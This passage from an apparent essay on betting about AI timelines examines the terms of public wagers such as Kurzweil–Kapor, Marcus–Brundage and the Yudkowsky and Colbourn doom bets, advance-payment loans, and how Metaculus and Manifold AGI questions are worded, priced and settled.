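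The computer then has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A computer could therefore convince every judge that it was a person and still fail if they ranked the real people as more human.

A committee of three picks the judges and writes the detailed rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or name someone to serve instead, and those two members choose the third. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone with a middle position. The committee has real power because the general rules don't specify whether a computer must pass one trial in a session or all of them. Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money, and a final one takes place in 2029. The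 deadline is the end of that year, though the bet's short wording, "By 2029", leaves this unclear.

Kurzweil did not claim victory in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made news for supposedly passing a Turing test. He found it lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long run of dubious claims that machines had passed. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* reported that he still expected a machine to pass by 2029 and thought the date might be conservative.

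Forecasters have mostly sided with him. The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in September 2025, with 524 forecasters. A related question on a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test had a median date of April 2029. The figures suggest that forecasters consider the second test harder, so "passes the Turing test" means little unless the rules are specified.

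### Caplan as judge of his own bet

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Bryan Caplan expects the change to take decades, as it did with electricity. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of their bet, which covers both outcomes. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, real world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

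Karnofsky's break-even probability is one in six, or about 17%. Output would have to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple over the full twenty years. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost over every earlier twenty-year period. If he won through the lower threshold, he might not be able to use the money after the collapse, a problem common to bets on catastrophe. That threshold also doesn't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved world output would win him the bet.

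Unlike the growth wager, this bet doesn't rely on official statistics. Karnofsky worried that AI systems might build huge amounts of things in space for their own purposes, and that no country would count them. Caplan has promised to include such production, but the terms also make him the one who estimates it, and he loses $5,000 if his estimate is high enough. The wording partly offsets this conflict of interest, because Karnofsky needs Caplan to find it only "plausible" that output crossed a threshold, which is a lower standard than more likely than not. If either man dies before the bet is settled, no money changes hands, but a substitute judge from a list that Caplan chose will still name a winner.

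Caplan says he is humbled by Karnofsky's trust. His reputation as a bettor is probably worth more to him than $5,000, which gives him a reason to judge fairly. The arrangement would be much riskier between strangers, or with $200,000 at stake.

### Marcus's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, has been trying for years to get optimists to bet. In 2022 he challenged Elon Musk to a bet based on five tasks for AI. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, and Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's, but Musk didn't reply.

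Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to a bet with Gary Marcus. Their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, sets out the terms. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning a new video game within hours. Two need professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without imaginary cases and writing the 10,000 lines of code. The other four are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The two men left out robotics, partly because Brundage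 had paid less attention to it.

Requiring eight tasks out of ten is severe, because even if AI managed all six of the easier ones, Brundage would still need two of the last four. Unlike Barnett's bet, which depended on the easiest items on its list, this one depends on the hardest. A reader remarked that few humans can win a Pulitzer or a Nobel, so AI could match people across most intellectual work and Brundage could still lose.

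Brundage also gave long odds. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Brundage's break-even probability is about 91%. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the bet decides only who picks the charities. They asked readers in a note not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflected Brundage's confidence.

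A panel that both men accept will decide the bet, which may take months. It must judge whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody had tried it. Brundage therefore won't lose just because no company wanted to build a system that writes obituaries, but the judges may have to rule on systems that don't exist. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, the parties limited it to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and set the passing score at 20 papers out of 20.

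In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Metaculus also put the chance of AI reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030 at 99%, so the forecasters' doubts were presumably about the harder tasks and the earlier deadline. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, put the number of tasks solved by September 2026 at "approximately zero". He has an interest in a low count, and the panel will make its own count.

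Marcus says in the same post that he has twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet, first over a 2024 prediction and then over a similar one in August 2026, and that Musk did not respond either time. He also has a narrower wager with Nathan Young on whether Waymo or Tesla makes more progress with robotaxis. In June 2025, forecasts on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) put Marcus's chance of winning at about 66%, but only eight people had made a forecast.

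### Letting Metaculus decide

Bettors can use a forecasting platform's criteria and judge instead of choosing their own. Vasco Grilo did this in an offer to people who expect superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, within a few years. He would pay $10,000, adjusted for inflation, if a Metaculus question on superintelligence resolved unambiguously by the end of 2028, and the other person would pay him the same amount if it hadn't resolved by then.

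A commenter pointed out that for Grilo's counterparty to win, superintelligence must arrive, and Metaculus must still exist, must not have removed or reworded the question, and must have recognised the arrival in time. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 but worked quietly and went unrecognised until 2030, Grilo would collect $10,000 despite being wrong.

The extra condition means the other person needs a higher chance of superintelligence to expect a profit. Suppose that, if superintelligence arrives by the deadline, there is an 80% chance that Metaculus also resolves the question by then. If p is the chance that superintelligence arrives by the deadline, the other person wins with probability 0.8p. At even odds, they can expect a profit only if 0.8p exceeds 50%, so p must exceed 62.5%.

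Grilo replied that a change in the question wouldn't obviously favour either side, and that he would cancel the bet if the criteria changed, unless both parties wanted to continue. He was also willing to move the deadline. The cancellation clause covers rewording but not a slow decision or a closed website, since under his terms he is paid if the question is unresolved. A later deadline would help if the decision were slow. Another commenter noticed that the question measured the time from "weak AGI" to superintelligence, so a dispute about the first date could delay the resolution. Grilo said no money would change hands if the question resolved ambiguously. That is fair to both sides if Metaculus formally closes the question, but not if the dispute leaves it open past 2028.

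Even people who sincerely believed in short timelines had good reasons to refuse these terms. Grilo suspected that people turned him down because they didn't believe in short timelines, and he may have been right about some of them.

### What a checkable milestone leaves out

An MMLU score is easy to look up, but Barnett, who bet on one, didn't think it was much evidence of when AI would transform the economy. He observed that AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and that researchers usually responded by devising harder ones. A Nobel-calibre discovery would be far stronger evidence, but honest judges could disagree for months about whether a machine had made one.

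A bet on a checkable milestone can miss the bettors' actual disagreement. Suppose two people both give a milestone a 75% chance of being reached by 2030, and both think AGI can't arrive without it. If the milestone is reached, one sees a 10% chance that AGI will also have arrived by 2030, and the other sees a 50% chance. Their probabilities of AGI by 2030 are 7.5% and 37.5%, yet they have no disagreement about the milestone to bet on. To bet on their disagreement about AGI, they would need a milestone much closer to it and a judge they both trusted to decide whether that milestone had been reached.

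## Bets in which the winner may have no use for the money

When a bet is on a milestone very close to strong AI, rather than on a benchmark score, AI may change what the winnings are worth. Suppose Ana can bet Ben $1,000 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2032. She can't collect if she is right, because everyone will be dead, and she owes Ben $1,000 if she is wrong. So she should refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure of the catastrophe, and Ben learns nothing about her beliefs from her refusal.

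A good outcome causes a milder version of the same problem. If AI makes them both ten times richer, Ana collects $1,000 when she hardly needs it, but if AI disappoints, she has to pay $1,000 out of an ordinary income. She therefore needs better odds than her beliefs alone would suggest, and Ben may wrongly conclude that she doubts her own timeline.

### Payment in advance

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay first. The believer can spend the money immediately and repays a larger sum only if the world still exists at the deadline. The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called this an "uninsurance policy", because the believer pays out only if things go well. He thought that someone who received $1 might owe $2 after twelve years with collateral, or perhaps $4 without it.

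Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

Most of the detailed terms favour Caplan. He wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, or if someone deliberately uses an AI to end the world, though he would then have trouble collecting. If everyone appears to be alive, Yudkowsky can't argue that they are in a simulation or that an AI is deceiving them. Caplan's heirs can claim the money if he dies, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir must pay as long as the inheritance is worth more than $200.

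Yudkowsky receives $100 for certain and repays $200 if the world survives. If we ignore interest, he breaks even if he gives the end of the world a 50% chance. But he has the use of the money for 13 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year above inflation, $200 due in 13 years is equivalent to about $136 today. He then breaks even when (1 − p) × 136 = 100, where p is the chance that the world ends in the way the bet describes, so p is about 27%.

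The bet also resembles a loan at about 5.5% annual interest after inflation, since the debt doubles in 13 years. Caplan himself sees it mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. He would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases. If Yudkowsky's discount rate were 5.5%, his break-even probability would be zero. Depending on his discount rate, taking the $100 could imply that he put the probability of the world ending above 50%, above 27%, or at no particular level.

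The bet is also about extinction, not the arrival of strong AI. Someone might think strong AI has a 60% chance of arriving before 2030 and, if it does, a 20% chance of having killed everyone by then. She would give Yudkowsky's side only a 12% chance of winning, so she could be right to refuse it even though she expects strong AI very soon.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who thinks AI may well kill everyone within a few years, has made at least three similar agreements. The largest is with Vasco Grilo, who also made the offer on superintelligence. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) says he sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group Colbourn supports that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation he chooses, €20,000 in January 2028,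 plus US consumer price inflation since April 2024.

Colbourn had told Grilo that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of leading to doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year.

In March 2025 a forum user called bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, if more than a billion people were alive on each date. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) provides a model contract so that others can copy the arrangement.

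In the third agreement, Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He considers this a much better deal than his first one because his money doubles in under four years. He adds that believers in doom should also like such a bet better now than in 2017, since AI has advanced faster than most people expected.

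The table shows each agreement first as a loan, then as a bet. The last two columns give the chance of catastrophe at which the borrower breaks even.

| Agreement | Paid at the start | Owed if the world survives | Real cost as a loan, per year | Break-even, no interest | Break-even, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 50% | 27% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 50% | 44% |
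| Colbourn and bruce, 2025 | $5,000 | $7,500 in two parts | About 20% | 33% | 29% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 | At least 19% | 50% | About 44% |

All four bets were still running in October 2026, although the first payment to bruce had fallen due in July. Colbourn put his chance of never having to repay Grilo at about 50%, so he expected to roughly break even before interest. He would have preferred a five-year deadline but accepted a shorter one to get the first such bet made.

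He bet mainly to show how seriously he takes the danger. He has offered to bet up to $250,000, and would rather have bet against someone who dismisses the risk than against a fellow effective altruist. As with the seven-year loan at 15%, the borrower may value the publicity more than the money.

### Why not borrow from a bank?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised this objection in 2020, when he gave about a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030. Money would be useless to him after that point, so an ordinary bet made no sense for him. Payment in advance didn't help either, because a low-interest loan was a cheaper way to get money.

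His argument is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a bank had offered Yudkowsky a 13-year loan of $100 at 3% above inflation. If the world survived, he would repay the bank $147, compared with $200 to Caplan. If the world ended, he would repay neither. The bank loan is therefore better for him unless he is certain the world will end.

The sceptic, likewise, wants to lend at more than he could earn elsewhere. If both sides can borrow and save freely at the same rate, no rate for the bet suits them both, however much they disagree about AI. When two people do make such a bet, it is probably because one of them can't borrow cheaply or because they enjoy the publicity.

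Colbourn is an example of the first. A commenter on Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman, said that Colbourn could have borrowed $10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about $15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks turned him down because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise above 15% and he could lose his collateral. Grilo added that someone in Colbourn's position should borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the bet, and then do both. This advice is sound, so an expensive bet is evidence of a strong belief in doom only if the borrower has already used up cheaper credit.

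Caplan thinks believers in doom would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years if they took their own views seriously, but he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. However, someone who gives doom a 60% chance has a 40% chance of living with the debts, and might reasonably refuse to risk bankruptcy for a few years of luxury. Habit also affects spending. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, notes that even people who know they will die soon change their non-medical spending surprisingly little.

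### Spending the money in time

Payment in advance helps the believer only if she spends more before the end than she otherwise would have. If she has $50,000 in savings that she doesn't plan to touch, another $100 doesn't help her. A commenter on Grilo's post claimed that a bet on doom couldn't be good for anyone who didn't plan to spend all their money before the debt fell due.

Colbourn replied that he had an immediate use for the money. He thinks that a donation to the campaign group PauseAI in 2024 could help prevent the catastrophe, and that it was worth much more than twice the same donation in 2028. This answers the objection, but it also makes the bet less informative. If he is right about PauseAI, he gains from the bet even if he is certain to repay double, so his willingness to bet might reflect confidence in PauseAI more than confidence in a date.

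A bettor can also be right about doom but wrong about its timing. *You can't really bet on doom* gives the example of someone who bets on a collapse between 2028 and 2030. She loses the bet because there is an economic boom instead, and then a rogue AI destroys civilisation in 2032.

### Default and collateral

The sceptic pays up front in return for a promise of later payment from someone who expects to be dead before it is due. Jones thought this was the main obstacle to such contracts.

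Grilo estimated how much of this counterparty risk he could accept. He assumed that shares would earn 5% a year after inflation, so €10,000 would grow to about €12,000 by January 2028. Colbourn would owe him €20,000, so Grilo needed to expect to receive at least 60% of it to do as well as he would with shares. He expected to receive about 90%. He would lose the same amount whatever the reason for a missed repayment, so a high interest rate may compensate the lender for the risk of default and needn't reflect any view about AI.

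One commenter thought it would be irrational to trust anyone in Colbourn's position, because a person who expects the world to end within four years has little reason to protect his reputation, and if he thinks extra money could help prevent the disaster, he has a moral argument for spending it and worrying about the debt later. Colbourn replied that he values his reputation more than the sums involved, and that sacrificing the common good for short-term gain is the attitude that created the danger. Grilo expected the world to look much the same at the end of 2027, so he didn't think Colbourn would feel more desperate by then.

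Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn receives $10,000 and locks up $20,000 to guarantee repayment, he has $10,000 less to spend before the end than if he had made no bet. Stein-Perlman pointed out that he would do better to donate $10,000 of his own money. Colbourn answered that he planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving beyond the next five years. Locking up money he wouldn't have spent is a much smaller sacrifice, but having that money also suggests that he could have funded the donation himself.

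A house is better collateral because the owner can keep living in it, as a reader of Jones's post pointed out in favour of mortgages. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court probably wouldn't enforce a bet secured on his house. He also considered automated cryptocurrency contracts, which would have to hold far more than the debt in case prices fell. bruce's template words the repayment as a conditional gift, though he doesn't guarantee that a court would enforce that either.

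### When AI changes the value of a dollar

Extinction is the extreme case of a general problem, and a short formula covers all of it. Take a contract that costs q dollars and pays $1 if strong AI arrives by the deadline. Let p be the buyer's probability that it will, m1 the value to her of an extra dollar if it does, and m0 the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. If AI arrives she gains 1 − q dollars, each worth m1 to her. Otherwise she loses q dollars, each worth m0. She breaks even when p(1 − q)m1 = (1 − p)q·m0, which gives a fair price of

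q = p·m1 / (p·m1 + (1 − p)·m0).

If p is 40% and a dollar is worth half as much after AI arrives, the price is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. Only the ratio of m1 to m0 matters. The table shows how the price varies for a buyer whose belief stays at 40%. The third and fourth rows assume logarithmic utility, as Wolfers and Zitzewitz did for their traders.

| Value of a dollar if AI arrives, relative to if it doesn't | Possible reason | Fair price |
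|---|---|---|
| Double | AI takes over the buyer's profession | 57 cents |
| The same | AI makes no difference to her finances | 40 cents |
| Half | She becomes twice as rich | 25 cents |
| A tenth | She becomes ten times as rich | 6 cents |
| Nothing | AI kills everyone | 0 cents |

To infer a buyer's belief from a price, we need to know how much of its value she expects money to keep if she wins. A buyer who is only just willing to pay 25 cents for a contract that pays a dollar might put the probability at 25%, 40% or 77%, depending on whether she expects the dollar to keep all, half or a tenth of its value.

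People who expect to become richer can still bet with each other, but at different odds. Ana, who put the chance of AI at 30%, and Ben, who put it at 15%, were both happy with a price of 22.5%. If each expects a dollar to be worth half as much to them after AI arrives, Ana won't pay more than about 18% and Ben will sell at anything above about 8%. Ana would now refuse the old price, although neither has changed their mind about AI.

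The growth wager has a version of this problem, since MacAskill's side wins only if the US economy booms. Indexing the stakes to consumer prices protects the winners' purchasing power, but they would still need the money less. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* reduces the problem by settling as soon as official figures show a qualifying quarter, instead of waiting until 2033. If the winners were only 15% richer by then, a dollar would be worth about 87% as much to them, and the break-even probability would rise from 20% to about 22%. If they were already twice as rich, or expected to be soon, it would rise to about 33%. The same adjustment applies to Moll, who can offer generous odds partly because losing $40,000 would hurt less in a boom.

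The value of MacAskill's winnings is harder to judge because they would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to human survival. An extra $40,000 might do more good than usual if the danger were growing quickly and the charities were short of money, or very little if newly rich AI investors had already given them more than they could use.

Paying the believer in advance removes m1 from her calculation, because she receives the money before AI arrives and repays it only if AI doesn't arrive, when a dollar is worth m0. But advance payment also brings back the problems of interest and default, so it seems a poor choice when the bettors expect AI to make them only slightly richer.

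In a few bets, this problem affects both sides equally. The economist Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox bet on which kind of AGI will dominate first once some kind dominates humans. Fox explains in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that Hanson wins if it is closely based on emulations of human brains, and Fox wins if it isn't. Neither can win until AGI is dominant, so if a dollar is worth the same to each of them whichever kind dominates, its value doesn't affect the odds. If it is worth nothing either way, they have no financial reason to care who wins.

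### Shares of wealth, time and reputation

Because AI might make everyone richer, bettors could stake a share of their net worth instead of a fixed sum. Suppose two people have $200,000 each, and both stake 1%, or $2,000 at today's wealth. If AI makes them both ten times richer, the loser pays $20,000. Under logarithmic utility, each dollar is then worth a tenth as much to the winner, so the payment matters as much to her as $2,000 would today.

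Setting the stake as a percentage of the loser's wealth works only if both fortunes grow together. If the believer owns shares in AI companies and the sceptic does not, she could have $2 million when she wins and collect 1% of his unchanged $200,000. The loser also has a reason to understate his wealth, and few people would want to show an opponent their accounts. Stakes defined as a number of shares in a stock index, which bruce suggests instead of cash, would be much easier to check, but neither method helps a believer who expects to be dead by the time she wins.

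Kokotajlo wanted knowledge and help more than money, so he tried to design bets that would pay him in those. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?*, made three suggestions to people with longer timelines:

- He pays them now, and they promise to admit publicly that he was right, and give him a platform, if they later move a long way towards his view.
- He pays them for a recorded two-hour conversation about timelines, with the right to a second one later.
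- They spend a fixed share of their working hours on projects of his choice for five years, and he then spends the same share of his on theirs for the rest of his life.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher with longer timelines, replied to each. He would accept the first, but said he would admit that Kokotajlo had been right even if he weren't paid to. He named a maximum price of $4,000 for four hours of conversation under the second, though he doubted that either of them would change his mind, and said he would probably do it for free once he was less busy. He refused the third because he expected to be perhaps 10 to 100 times less productive on research he didn't believe in. Kokotajlo accepted that criticism.

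The exchange of working hours is the closest of the three to payment in advance, since Kokotajlo gets the help while he thinks it can still make a difference, but it is a huge commitment to ask of anyone. The conversations are more practical, but they are hardly bets, since another reader offered to have one without payment. It would be difficult to work out anyone's probability of strong AI from any of these trades.

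A public admission can be given without any money changing hands, but the person who owes it usually decides whether it is due. Kokotajlo saw that his first suggestion would give people a reason to decide that he was wrong. Written rules can help, as in Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a market on whether Yudkowsky will admit that he was wrong within 24 months of most of the economy becoming automated. A sarcastic or partial admission doesn't count, and the market is void if every human dies within that time. A sceptic's admission to a believer in doom would have to come before the catastrophe to be of any use. The bettors would need to tie it to some warning sign, so they would again have to choose a proxy milestone.

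Hanson suggested trading something that people would want in a disaster. In *Refuge Markets* he proposed tickets to shelters, which would stay valuable until very close to the end. If traders began to fear a catastrophe, the price should rise. He later suggested comparing it with the price of a place at a resort, and argued in *Compare Refuge, Resort* that the tickets need only a substantial chance of being honoured. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* objects that people who bet on such a risk still make money only if the disaster happens. Someone who correctly sees a 2% chance of catastrophe will probably lose money and look foolish. The tickets may also be less useful for AI, because a shelter might save people from a nuclear war but not from a hostile superintelligence. Its tickets would then stay cheap however worried traders became.

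A believer in doom can also bet on an event that makes her survival more likely, such as a law that halts the construction of large data centres. If she won, she would expect to live long enough to spend the money. If she gives the law a 20% chance and a dollar would be worth twice as much to her if it passed, the formula gives a fair price of 33 cents. She has a good reason to buy at 30 cents, but anyone who read that price as her probability would overestimate the chance she gives the law.

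## How markets and forecasting questions on AGI are worded and settled

MacAskill and Moll posted extra clauses when they found gaps in the terms of their growth wager. Traders on Kalshi or Polymarket can't amend the terms this way. Hundreds of strangers trade on the same wording, some of them bought because of how they read it, and a third party decides who has won.

### How each site produces its number

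Kalshi and Polymarket each use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. If one person offers 16 cents for a Yes contract and another offers 84 cents for a No, the exchange pairs them and holds their combined dollar until settlement. A large order to buy takes the lowest-priced contracts first, then moves to higher prices. Suppose traders are offering to sell 100 Yes contracts at 12 cents, 200 at 14 and 400 at 20. Someone who buys 500 at once pays $80, an average of 16 cents each, and raises the lowest asking price from 12 cents to 20.

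Professional firms called market makers post many of the waiting offers. On Kalshi, these firms include Kalshi Trading, an affiliate of the exchange. New York's attorney general is investigating the affiliate's role, according to Torpey's *Kalshi Says It's Not Like Predatory Sportsbooks*.

Traders on Manifold don't need to find another person to trade with, because they trade with an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. In the simplest version, the market has a pool of Yes and No shares, and the probability of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total. The formula keeps the number of Yes shares multiplied by the number of No shares constant.

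A pool of 100 Yes and 100 No shares gives a probability of 50%. If a trader spends 50 units of mana, Manifold's play money, on Yes, the mana becomes 50 shares of each kind, which brings the pool to 150 of each. The trader then receives Yes shares from the pool until the product of the two share counts is back to 10,000, which leaves 66.7 Yes and 150 No. The trader has bought 83.3 Yes shares at an average price of 0.60, and the probability has risen to 69%. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise it only to 52.4%. A Manifold market can therefore show a probability even if almost nobody has traded in it.

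On a Metaculus question about a date, each forecaster draws a probability curve over the possible dates. The site merges the curves, giving more weight to recent ones, and the headline date is the median of the merged curve. A forecaster's logarithmic score depends on the probability density they gave to the correct date. Doubling that density adds the same number of points whether it was high or low. A narrow curve therefore scores higher than a wide one if it is concentrated around the correct date, and much lower if it isn't.

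Manifold also has markets on dates, but some of them display an average instead of a median. If strong AI were equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2031 or 2060, the median would be 2031 and the average would be late 2039. Most people's forecasts for AGI have a long tail of late dates, so an average will usually be later than a median even when the forecasters agree.

### What the two Metaculus questions require

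Metaculus' two main AGI questions, both opened in 2020, are *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which sets a higher standard. Each requires a "single unified software system" (Metaculus, 2023) to meet all four of its criteria. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, or describe its progress in a game. This requirement rules out four specialised programs behind one menu.

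| Question | What the system must do | Do current models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, a text-only award | Probably |
| Weakly general | Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to | Probably |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | They reach the score, but the training limit is hard to check |
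| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Not clearly |
| First general | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Not clearly |
| First general | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware | Not clearly |
| First general | Average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | They reach the average, but perhaps not the minimum in every subject |
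| First general | Solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS with a single answer to each | Probably close |

The exam criteria were the first to look easy to meet. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, when 600 was roughly the 75th percentile. It also reported a score of 87.5% on WinoGrande, a large set of Winograd schemas. Newer models are much stronger, but AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in it.

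The Loebner contest hasn't run since 2019, so no system can win its silver prize. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was prompted to play a particular character. The first criterion therefore looks achievable, though a stricter committee might want longer conversations.

The easier question probably remains open because of Montezuma's Revenge. The game was notorious among AI researchers because a player must do many things in the right order before scoring any points. Specialised programs have explored it thoroughly, but often with far more practice than the question allows or by returning to saved positions. A company has little commercial reason to test whether its main chatbot can learn a 1984 game in under 100 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might well manage it. The Next Web's *Jensen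 Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar interactive games, the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. But those games are visually much simpler than Montezuma's Revenge and don't require the player to react in real time.

The harder question depends mostly on the robotics requirement. A company could have a system that does most office work years before it has one that can assemble a model Ferrari. The MMLU criterion may also cause trouble, because the test itself contains errors. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A model that knew virology perfectly could score below 75% because the answer key is faulty.

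Metaculus's AGI questions can be settled without a public demonstration if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system meets the criteria. OpenAI or Google could therefore close a question with a statement, but it would have to address the actual criteria rather than announce "AGI" in general terms. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The page for the easier question identifies its author only as Anthony.

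### How the Metaculus dates have moved

The table gives the median forecast on each date for which a copy survives, including one copy in Longterm Wiki. The dates in brackets mark the middle half of the distribution, from 25% to 75% cumulative probability.

| Forecast as of | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 (September 2025 to October 2029) | |
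| 22 February 2025, or somewhat earlier | | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) |
| 9 August 2025 | | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
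| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

From December 2024 to June 2026, the median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 18 months later, so it remained about two years away.

AI progress had probably made forecasters expect the system sooner than they otherwise would have, even though their median date moved later. A median has to move later when time passes and the system doesn't arrive. Suppose someone agreed with the whole curve in December 2024 and learned nothing over the next 18 months except that the system hadn't arrived. About 40% of her probability would have been on dates that were now past. Removing those dates and scaling up the rest would put her median at roughly March 2029, using straight lines between the published points. The actual median in June 2026 was nine months earlier than that,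 though some of the forecasters had been replaced by others in the meantime.

Between June and October 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved earlier by almost ten months, and the median for the first general AI by more than two years. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in that period is an obvious possible cause, but the medians alone don't distinguish its effect from that of other events over the summer.

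The 25% point of the latest curve for weakly general AI is 23 September 2026, more than a month before the date of the forecast. The community was therefore giving more than a one-in-four chance to dates that had already passed, although the question was still open. Some of this may come from people who haven't updated their forecasts. Giving probability to past dates could also be sensible, because the question settles on the date the developers first describe the system in public, and the judges might recognise only later that it met the criteria. For example, a forecaster who thinks Astra already qualifies should put probability on early September.

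A reader who is sure that no existing system qualifies should discard the probability on past dates, as the imaginary forecaster did. The median, estimated by the same rough method, then moves from September 2027 to about November 2028.

### Manifold's AGI markets

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the harder Metaculus question and its criteria. In April 2026, the market's expected date was about mid-May 2036. The Metaculus median was September 2032 in March and February 2033 in June. The Manifold figure is an average rather than a median, so the gap of more than three years doesn't necessarily mean that the market's 23 traders disagreed with Metaculus forecasters.

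Other users have tried to replace the criteria. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* uses a definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their AGI score weights ten cognitive categories equally. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 58%, and the market requires a score above 95%. A score is more informative than a list of four tests because anyone can see how far a model is from the threshold. But equal weighting is a choice, and a system with perfect scores in nine categories and 40% in the tenth would miss the threshold with 94%.

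Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will be settled after the Metaculus question resolves, when its creator will decide whether the system that met Metaculus's criteria is general enough to call AGI. The creator worries that a rigid model, unable to develop new capabilities for itself, might still meet those criteria. In April 2026 the market gave a 76% chance that the system wouldn't be general enough, although only seven people had traded.

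The creator of that market is unusually frank about who decides. On Manifold, the creator of a question normally settles it, so a trader is partly predicting one person's judgement. The rule "I'll know it when I see it" covers cases that a written list would miss. It is a poor rule for strangers staking money, but traders here stake only mana, Manifold's play money.

### What an announcement contract measures

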